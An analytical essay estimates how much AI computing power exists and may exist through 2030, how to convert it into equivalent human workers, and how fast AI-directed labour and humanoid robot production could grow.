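Electricity delays new chips more than it limits how many companies can afford to run. A B300 needs 3.5 kilowatts, including overhead. At eight cents a kilowatt-hour, running it at full power for a year costs about $2,450, compared with $43,000 for the chip. A company that can pay for the chip can outbid most other users of electricity, but it may still have to wait. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Grid connections often cause delays, and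 many developers have installed gas turbines on site to avoid them. xAI did this to open a 140-megawatt site in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. But Latitude Media's *AI's power needs are growing exponentially* reports a backlog of orders for new turbines, so not every developer can do this at once.

Running data centres flexibly could make more power available than building new turbines. Grids are built to meet demand in their busiest hours, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times, the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts. That cut equals about 22 hours of full shutdown a year. Operators still have technical problems to solve before they can do this.

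Single sites face a tighter power limit than the industry as a whole. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, while the largest American power plant generates about 7. Companies could avoid this limit by linking several data centres with fibre-optic cable.

Capital spending is the limit most likely to slow AI's growth first. The computing power that companies buy each year grows with their spending and with performance per dollar. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The largest cloud companies' capital spending has been growing about 1.7-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives 2.5-fold a year, which matches the growth in chip sales. If spending stayed level, the computing power bought each year would grow only 1.49-fold annually.

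AI capital spending can't keep growing 1.7-fold a year for long. Epoch AI estimates that it will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. At the current growth rate, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030. The cloud companies have largely paid for the build-out from their profits, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw down savings.

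### How the forecasts are doing

AI 2027 forecast 100 million H100-equivalents (H100e) by December 2027. The table compares its forecast over time with chips sold and chips running, assuming that installation takes one quarter after sale. The figures for the end of 2026 and 2027 assume that quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

| End of year | AI 2027 forecast | Sold | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
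| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 16 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 49 million | 39 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | 123 million | 98 million |

The forecast is on course, and is slightly too low when measured by sales. Sales in 2027 would need to be only 1.7 times those in 2026 for the total sold to reach 100 million. The number in operation is less certain, but it would be about 78 million at the end of 2027 if installation takes two quarters.

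Part of this accuracy is luck, because AI 2027 started with too high a figure and forecast growth that was too slow, and the two errors offset each other. It put the stock at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, whereas Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled in 2025 implies about 6.7 million.

AI 2027's forecasts of cost and power have been less accurate. It expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about half of Epoch AI's figure of 30. It also expected $600 billion of spending in 2026, but the actual rate is approaching $1 trillion. The industry has bought roughly the predicted amount of computing power, but it has needed far more money and electricity than predicted. This makes the last step to 100 million harder than AI 2027 expected.

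Power projections for 2030 differ more widely. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* cites a projection by RAND, an American policy institute, that AI data centres may need 68 gigawatts by 2027 and up to 327 by 2030. Ostrovsky extends the trend in the United States to 100 gigawatts by 2030, compared with an average of 120 for all American industry in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. At that share, 100 gigawatts in the United States would correspond to about 140 worldwide, less than half of RAND's upper figure.

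Assumptions about spending could account for a gap of that size. If spending stays at its 2026 level and performance per dollar keeps rising 1.49-fold a year, vendors will have sold about 400 million H100e by the end of 2030. If sales instead keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will be about 1.9 billion. At the end of 2025 each H100e needed 1.2 to 1.5 kilowatts, including overhead. If that halves to about 0.65 kilowatts, the chips would need about 260 gigawatts with level spending and more than 1,200 with continued sales growth, a third of the world's average electricity generation in 2025. Ostrovsky's figure therefore looks low unless spending falls or chips become much more efficient. Sustaining that sales growth through 2030 looks unachievable unless AI first speeds up economic growth enough to pay for it.

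## Converting computing power into equivalent workers

To convert chips into workers, forecasters divide the computing power available for running AI by the computing power that one worker's output takes:

equivalent workers = (peak FLOP/s × share used for running AI × utilisation) ÷ FLOP/s per worker

Suppose a company has a million H100e, uses half to run AI and half to train it, and reaches 15% of the 8-bit peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s per H100e. It then has 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s for running AI workers, which is enough for 150,000 workers if each needs 10^15 FLOP/s, or 15 million if each needs 10^13.

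Estimates of the FLOP/s per worker differ by a factor of several hundred, far more than estimates of the number of chips do. Forecasters have based the per-worker estimates on the human brain, the size of training runs, the amount of text a model produces and the price of finished work.

### Starting from the brain

The brain method uses the computing power that would be enough to do what a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimates this at 10^15 FLOP/s. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. He thinks a neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. A simple model needs about one operation to represent the effect of each signal, and he allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 FLOP/s,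 and multiplying the high ones gives 10^17.

The model must also compute whether each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which gives the same range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. He adds nothing for the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, because he expects them to need much less computing. His firing rates are lower than those in many earlier estimates, and a rate of 10 spikes per second would raise the top of the range tenfold.

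He compared this result with several others:

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Image recognition by the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, using neural networks that predict its signals | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Communication between neurons, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
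| Energy needed to erase information, on the brain's 20 watts | at most about 7 × 10^21 |

The visual cortex row shows how rough these estimates are. An image-recognition network needs about 10^9 operations per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognise. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that this task takes up 1% of the visual cortex and that matching human performance would take 100 times as much computing as the network uses. He calls these two assumptions "very made-up". The visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so his estimate for the whole brain is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

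The energy limit isn't a firm upper bound either, because the brain needn't erase information the way a computer does. Carlsmith estimates an under 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to match the human brain, but a cleverer design might need far less. Dividing the available computing power by his figure therefore gives a cautious count of equivalent workers, provided that someone has written software as good as a brain. The count doesn't measure how much work current models do per chip.

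### Starting from a training run

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimated the size of an AI workforce without counting chips. He calculated that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That would be 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

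In a footnote, Karnofsky assumed that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years. Both assumptions are based on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, which estimated how much computation it would take to train AI that could transform the economy, and used this to forecast when that would happen. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's model starts with an estimate of the brain's computing power, which she took from Carlsmith. The training-run method is therefore not an independent check on the brain method.

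Karnofsky's 10^14 is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using her 10^15 with the same training run would reduce the count to 32 million. He replies that her central assumptions would raise the total, because they also include a much larger training run. That is correct, but a larger training run would come later, so the higher total applies to a later year.

The result is in copy-years, so the number of copies depends on how long they run. If a training run of 10^30 FLOP lasted 100 days, the same computer could run about 1.2 billion copies at once for 100 days. At 40% utilisation, that computer would need about 290 million H100e, six times what vendors will have sold worldwide by the end of 2026 if current trends continue. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, which is closer to what developers can manage today, Karnofsky's division gives 317,000 copy-years.

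For language models, this calculation doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, while running the model takes about two operations per weight for each token it produces. The computing used to train a model of any size could therefore produce about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, that is about 90 trillion tokens. If a day of human work corresponds to 240,000 tokens, this output equals 375 million days of work, or about a million workers for a year. Real totals would differ because chips run less efficiently when serving users, and developers now also train models by having them attempt tasks.

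This relation also shows why forecasts for future models disagree so much. Take the million workers above and suppose that training grows 10,000-fold:

- If developers spend all the extra computing on more data, running costs stay flat and the same calculation gives 10 billion workers.
- If model size and data each grow 100-fold, it gives 100 million.
- If only the model grows, it still gives 1 million.

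The average of these three results is 3.4 billion, but it is determined almost entirely by the largest. The geometric mean is 100 million. Neither is a forecast, and finding out which kind of growth is likely would be more useful. The computing power needed to run each AI worker could plausibly stay flat if engineers keep finding efficiencies, but this is an assumption about future software that can't be confirmed by counting chips.

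### Counting tokens

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI had the hardware to run. It divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number a person processes in a working day.

The first input is OpenAI's chips, which Epoch AI estimated at 1.1 million H100 equivalents, with about 480,000 (44%) running models for users. At 5% to 30% utilisation, these perform roughly 10^25 FLOP a day. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, uses between 50 and 300 billion weights for each token. At two operations per weight, a token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

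Epoch AI also estimated the number of tokens from usage. ChatGPT was probably handling about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter for companies that use the model through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google had reported 980 trillion tokens for July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day, so the estimate is at least of the right order of magnitude.

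Epoch AI used a human thinking speed of 380 words a minute. Over eight hours, that comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 79 million workers.

That calculation treats a token from GPT-5 as equal to a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore made a second estimate from software tasks that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had given to both people and models. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives an estimate of 2.4 to 24 million equivalent workers.

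Epoch AI's overall median is 7 million equivalent workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the task-based range and less than a tenth of the result from thinking speed, so it depends mainly on METR's tasks. Relying on them seems right to me, because they at least measure work that somebody needed done. But they are all software tasks. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would think while translating it, so the same chips would replace more translators than programmers.

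### The brain method on OpenAI's chips

Epoch AI also applied the brain method to these chips. A rate of 10^25 FLOP a day is 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, enough for 116,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. It calls this "around 500×" smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is 70 times larger.

Epoch AI doesn't show how it got the figure of 500. The figure would be correct for an estimate of 50 million workers, so the comparison may be left over from an earlier version that gave more weight to thinking speed.

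Even the factor of 70 mixes units, because the 116,000 simulated brains run day and night while each of Epoch AI's workers does eight hours a day. A brain running for 24 hours does three days' work, so the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, and the gap shrinks to a factor of about 20.

The rest of the gap comes from the computing power per worker. Sharing 10^25 FLOP a day among 7 million workers gives each of them 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s over an eight-hour day. That is a twentieth of Carlsmith's best guess but inside his range. Under the estimate from thinking speed, a worker processing 8.4 tokens a second would need only 1 × 10^12 to 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is below that range.

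The more likely explanation is that words are a small part of what a brain produces, although language models may simply be more efficient than brains. While someone thinks at 380 words a minute, their brain is also processing what they see, controlling their body and learning from what happens, and a job may need all of that. Tokens would then measure translation work reasonably well but nursing poorly.

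### Pricing an hour of work

Another method starts from the cost of finished work. It requires data on how long people take to do the same tasks, and Understanding AI reports that METR hired programmers and timed them. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes a person about eight hours.

The blog post *Compute as People* combines such times with the prices that developers charge for their models. About $80 of model use did some 13 hours of human work, which is roughly $6 per hour of work. Renting an H100 from Amazon cost about twice that per hour, so an hour of expert work took half an hour on an H100. Nvidia's installed chips at the end of 2024, about 4 million H100e, could do 8 million hours of work every hour. Comparing this with a billion knowledge workers, the post concludes that AI could add about 1% to their number.

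That comparison doesn't account for the 43-hour working week. Eight million hours of work every hour is 1.34 billion hours a week. At 43 hours each, that equals 31 million workers, or 3% of the billion workers.

Using prices also introduces errors, because a model's price includes the developer's profit and a large developer pays less for chips than Amazon's ordinary customers do. If the developer pays $3 an hour for an H100, $6 covers up to two hours of chip time, and the count of equivalent workers falls to a quarter. If half the $6 is profit, this lower count doubles. The method is probably accurate to within a factor of five for the tasks it covers.

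Those are tasks that the models completed successfully, and harder work costs more. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, agents used $123 of computing in an eight-hour run, compared with about $1,855 to pay a human expert. That is about $15 an hour, over twice the $6 above, and the agents' results weren't always as good as a person's. The agents read 29 million tokens and wrote only half a million, so counting only the tokens written leaves out most of their work, although reading is cheaper per token, especially when the system can reuse text it has already processed.

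### The same methods on 2026 chips

OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. If 44% of them were still running models, that share came to 750,000. If sales follow the trend described earlier, the world will have about 39 million H100e in operation at the end of 2026, and the same share would be 17 million. The table shows how many workers each method gives for these two amounts, counting a worker as someone who works eight hours a day, every day. It assumes that everything except the number of chips stays as it was in 2025.

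| Method | OpenAI, autumn 2025 | OpenAI, end of 2025 | World, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s | 350,000 | 540,000 | 12 million |
| Price of finished tasks | 2.9 million | 4.5 million | 100 million |
| Tokens, Epoch AI's median | 7 million | 11 million | 250 million |
| Tokens, thinking speed only | 79 million | 120 million | 2.8 billion |

People work about 8 trillion hours a year. The results for the world would amount to 0.4%, 4%, 9% and roughly 100% of that. Someone could cite the lowest result to argue that AI is negligible, or the highest to argue that it already matches humanity.

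The two middle rows are the most useful for work that AI can already do. They agree to within a factor of three, but both depend on METR's software tasks, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Scaling Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI up to the whole world would give a range from 14 million to more than 10 billion equivalent workers.

Newer hardware probably makes these figures too low. As noted earlier, the world's capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Changes in the models could raise or lower the estimates. If a 2026 model needs five times as many tokens as GPT-5 for an hour's work, the 250 million figure falls to 50 million.

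*Compute as People* forecast that AI would have enough computing power to do 10% of all knowledge work in 2026 and 100% in 2027, because running costs would fall at least tenfold a year. By its own measure, which ignores the difference in working hours, 17 million H100e would do 3.4% at the 2025 cost. Reaching 10% would require the cost of an hour's work to have fallen threefold since then, which is quite possible. Reaching 100% is harder because it requires the same fall in cost for all knowledge work, including work that models couldn't do at any price when the post appeared.

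### How expensive models change the count

Critics of Karnofsky's calculation have a good argument in the cost of reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o3, announced at the end of 2024, cost roughly $3,000 a task in its most expensive setting. If the first human-level systems cost that much to run, their population could not suddenly reach hundreds of millions.

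At $12 an hour, $3,000 pays for 250 hours on an H100. If the task replaces an hour of a person's work, matching one worker takes 250 chips. At 15% of their 8-bit peak, they perform 7.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 750 times what Karnofsky assumed. His 10^30 FLOP would then be enough to run about 420,000 copies for a year instead of 317 million.

Computing requirements like this have tended to fall. *Compute as People* notes that the price of text of GPT-4's quality fell from about $40 to $0.10 per million tokens in under two years. The same 400-fold fall would reduce 250 hours of chip time to about 40 minutes. But that price was for a fixed level of quality, and developers have also used cheaper computing to run their best models for longer on each answer. The chip time needed for the best available answer may therefore fall much more slowly.

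I think the objection is right about the first human-level systems but much weaker a few years later. If a company's first such system can do the work of 400,000 people, and the computing power needed for the same work then falls tenfold a year, it could do the work of 40 million two years later on the same chips. The company would have had two years' warning, which matters a lot for whether people could respond.

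Estimates can also count the same computing power twice. In a setting that uses a lot of computing, the system may attempt one problem many times and pick the best answer. A developer can use its chips to produce a few answers this way or many answers that each need little computing, so an estimate that combines the quality of the first with the quantity of the second is too high.

### What a headcount hides

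The number of copies running can be quite different from the number of equivalent workers. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day come to about 220 million a second. If each copy writes 80 tokens a second, about 2.7 million copies are running at once. The same tokens are equivalent to 7 million workers by Epoch AI's median and 79 million by thinking speed.

Speed matters most when one step has to wait for another. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours of work, including 100 hours of steps that must be done in sequence. At human speed, it will take at least 100 hours however many workers join. Copies that work ten times as fast could finish in ten hours, unless the slow steps are physical experiments, which faster thinking doesn't speed up. So a million copies at ten times human speed and ten million at human speed can both count as ten million equivalent workers but be suited to different tasks.

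Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so the thousandth copy working on a problem adds much less than the second. If a thousand copies worked on separate problems for different customers, each would add nearly as much as the first.

Failed tasks reduce the count further, and checking the work takes people's time. If a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person an hour, it needs two attempts on average for each success. Seven million workers' worth of attempts produces 3.5 million workers' worth of finished tasks. If a person needs ten minutes to check each attempt, every finished task takes 20 minutes of human work, and checking everything would occupy almost 1.2 million people. For some tasks a computer can do the checking, for example by running a program's tests.

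AI's uneven skills are harder to quantify. Most jobs mix tasks that AI does well with tasks it can't do at all, so 7 million equivalent workers can't take over 7 million jobs. How far AI can automate whole jobs is an economic question that needs to be tested separately. Dividing the headcount by a single "quality" factor doesn't account for this unevenness, because a worker who can do nine-tenths of a job may be worth anything from almost nothing to nearly a whole worker, depending on whether a colleague can help.

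### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

One developer, Anthropic, has published an actual count of its AI agents. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, describes how much of the company's research its model Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, while Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000.

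If each agent did as much per hour as a person, 30,000 of them working around the clock would equal about 117,000 people on 43-hour weeks. Counting tokens gives a wider range of 26,000 to 260,000 workers, if one person's working day is equivalent to 0.8 to 8 million tokens. This assumes that each agent writes 80 tokens a second without a pause, for a combined total of about 207 billion a day, roughly 1% of what Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI. Real agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to run or for people to reply, so the true figure should be lower.

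Even the bottom of that range is more than twice the combined staff of the leading AI companies in 2025, which Epoch AI estimated at roughly 10,000 people. If these agents were as useful as human researchers, Anthropic's research should have sped up enormously.

It has sped up, but by much less than that. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (November 2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The evidence for this is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material could be read in several ways.

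Output figures show a similar gap. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled total output. The increase was smaller than the increase in code because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa presents this conclusion as his own view and says others at METR disagree.

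The agents' limited independence explains some of the difference. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, which means it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did not operate without people in any of the work that Anthropic measured. Thirty thousand agents therefore need people to choose their tasks and judge many of their results, and they share a limited supply of chips for experiments. According to Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

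## Estimating the first years: directed workers and new robots

Until robots can do manual work well, AI can raise physical output only by helping people produce more, for example by designing factories for them to build. Even capable robots would take years to manufacture in large numbers. An estimate for the first years therefore has to cover both how much people could produce under AI direction and how many robots the world's factories could make.

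### People working under AI direction

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect very fast industrial growth to begin with AI directing human manual workers, followed by fully automated factories and then machines that build things at the scale of atoms. The first stage needs hardly any new equipment. Workers could wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AI could advise each of them in real time, find wasted effort across a whole factory and coordinate large building projects.

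Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold. They multiply three factors: 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run organisations and 2 for more manual workers. The product is 12, which they round to 10. They call their work a rough research note, and the evidence for the three factors is uneven.

The factor for workers comes mainly from studies of how much output varies between people in the same job. In one study of mostly manual jobs, one standard deviation was about 20% of average output. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the average, roughly one in 700, produces 1.6 times the average. A similar study gives 1.9. So to double output, AI would have to make almost everybody at least as productive as the best worker in several hundred. Some of the difference between workers comes from strength and years of practice,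 which advice can't supply. Davidson and Hadshar also note that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, but the top of that range is only a third above its midpoint.

For organisations, they cite research in which firms two standard deviations above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. They chose two standard deviations instead of three because AI can't quickly improve a firm's equipment without robots. Part of the remaining lead probably still comes from better machines and from better workers, whom the first factor already counts. Leading firms may also have higher prices or better locations, which their competitors can't all copy.

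The third factor is based on the assumption that office workers take manual jobs once AI does their old ones. Davidson and Hadshar say this "could easily be another 2X" but cite no data. If about 1 billion of the world's 3.6 billion workers do knowledge work and the rest do mostly physical work, moving all the knowledge workers to physical work would increase the number of physical workers only 1.4-fold. A factor of 2 is more plausible for a rich country, where a larger share of people work in offices.

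Multiplying the factors also assumes that equipment and materials keep up with the added labour. A factory that works one shift could hire a second and use the same machines at night, but a steelworks already runs around the clock. As an illustration, suppose output rises with the square root of labour when the equipment stays the same. The third column below uses low values of 1.5 and 1.7 from Davidson and Hadshar's ranges, and 1.4 from the calculation above.

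| | Original estimate | Same factors, fixed equipment | Low factors, fixed equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of workers | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Number of manual workers | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Effect of both on output | 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Total gain in output | 12 | 6 | 2.5 |

A range of 2.5 to 10 is easier to defend than a single figure of 10. The gain happens only once. Spread over five years, a tenfold gain means growth of 58% a year, and a 2.5-fold gain means 20%. After that, growth needs another source. Workers and governments might also reject the method. Davidson and Hadshar concede that it could reduce people's freedom, and that its speed depends on regulation and on how quickly people adapt.

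### How many robots the world makes

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated the output of five kinds of robot and how fast it grew between 2022 and 2025. The last column converts their doubling times into yearly growth.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
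| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 9% |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 22% |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 29% |

If yearly output of humanoid robots kept doubling every six months, it would grow from 16,000 in 2025 to 66 million in 2031 (16,000 × 2^12), for a total of 87 million over those years. Denain and Rivière extrapolate to about 75 million humanoids in 2031, which is probably the total built by then, with a doubling time slightly above six months. Their figure of 593 million wheeled robots makes sense only as a total, because yearly output on the same trend would be about 108 million.

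They don't trust the humanoid trend themselves. Doubling from a few hundred robots is much easier than doubling from 500,000, and most of today's buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. They trust the quadruped trend more because quadrupeds already do inspection and security work.

So far, the humanoid trend has nearly held. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year. According to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), a Chinese news report on the firm's later data, makers shipped over 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total above 38,000. Doubling every six months would have given about 18,000 in that quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 figure, a doubling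 time of just under seven months.

Other counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives a worldwide total of 19,100, from the research firm Smart Analytics Global. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese vendors alone shipped over 30,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites another industry body for its figure of over 40,000 from China.

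The counts can be partly checked against figures for AgiBot, the largest maker. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) reports that it shipped 5,168 robots in 2025. Counterpoint Research puts its shipments at 9,700 in the first half of 2026 and 28.8% of the third quarter's total, or about 4,600. The sum is roughly 19,500, close to the 20,000 that Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) says AgiBot had built by September. This agreement favours the lower counts, at least for AgiBot.

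Few of these robots do manual work. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, research and the collection of training data took over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, while manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%. Factories and warehouses together therefore received about 4,000 robots. Smart Analytics Global puts the share for "industrial and commercial" uses above 70%, presumably because it counts many service robots as commercial. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, and factory use was still at the trial stage.

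American makers are further behind. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that in July Tesla was still installing its first production lines for its Optimus robot and gave investors no production figure. Figure AI's *Ramping Figure 03 Production* says the company went from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. Running nonstop at that rate, a line would make 8,760 robots a year, but the company had delivered only a little over 350 Figure 03s.

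Market researchers expect growth to slow. Smart Analytics Global forecasts shipments of about 60,000 robots in 2026 and half a million by 2030, which would mean shipments double about every 16 months. IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 in 2030. Both forecasts would be far too low if robots became able to do most manual jobs.

### Growth after a sudden rise in demand

To estimate how fast production could grow in that case, Denain and Rivière looked at goods for which war suddenly raised demand. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock, and the ratio between the two.

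| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Camera-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

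They treat ratios of 1.4 to 2.2 as the most comparable, which excludes the higher ratio for rubber and the lower one for drones. Output of quadruped robots already grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. A shock of that size would raise the factor to between 3.2 and 5.1, so output would double roughly every five to seven months.

For humanoids, Denain and Rivière suppose that a shock comes at the end of 2027, by which time they assume the world makes about 200,000 a year and the doubling time has lengthened to nine months. Output is then growing 2.5-fold a year, and the shock raises that to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. After three years, output is between 9 and 34 million a year, close to their published range of 10 to 30 million.

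Robot production could grow faster or slower than wartime production did. Robots that could replace manual workers would be worth far more to buyers than any product in the table, so manufacturers could raise more money and would try harder to remove each obstacle. But wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, and a government at peace may not be willing to do anything similar. Even the synthetic rubber industry, which grew fastest, took the United States four years to build from almost nothing.

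### How long new factories take

Output can't rise far above its existing trend until new factories open. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China when money is no obstacle, although 10 to 12 is more common. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more. Converting an existing car factory is faster there, at six to ten months. Ford converted a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

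After a shock at the end of 2027, the first new Chinese factories would therefore open in the second half of 2028, and most new Western ones no earlier than the end of 2029. China already makes nearly all humanoid robots, so its shorter lead time matters more for the world total of robots.

The floor space needed is large but manageable. The American company Agility aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year at RoboFab, its 70,000-square-foot factory. Denain and Rivière assume that RoboFab will reach 60% of this target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, which is close to the rate for cars. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, the floor space of 37 Louisville plants. But RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 a year, so its output would have to rise at least twelvefold to match the assumption.

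Denain and Rivière estimate that building these factories would take 40,000 workers and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. Scaling up RoboFab's staffing plan of 500 people for 70,000 square feet gives almost 800,000. Even that is under 0.5% of the 186 million people who are unemployed, though many of them live far from the factories and would need training.

### The part that runs out first

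Most robot parts are plentiful. Manufacturers make about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. High-precision reducers, the gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one, are much scarcer. A humanoid needs one at each major joint, typically 20 to 40 in all. Dividing the world's yearly output of reducers by the number each robot needs gives the maximum number of humanoids that could be built each year with present supply.

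| Type of reducer | Made per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for joints that carry heavy loads | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, common in elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, for tight spaces such as wrists | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Every robot of this design needs all three types, so the limit is the lowest result, 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the output of 2025. This assumes that every reducer in the world goes into humanoids. If half of the cycloidal ones still went into factory arms and other machines, the limit would fall to 250,000.

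The number of robots that could be built also depends on their design. Denain and Rivière assumed a fairly simple robot without dexterous hands, whereas Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand. If hands like these tripled the number of reducers from 22 to 66, and all the extra ones were strain wave reducers, each robot would need 56 of that type and the supply would be enough for only 214,000 robots. Many jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing don't need such hands, though, and better software can partly make up for simple grippers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, regards estimates of robot parts as inherently speculative, because there is no standard list of parts and companies publish little about their supply. The limit of 500,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

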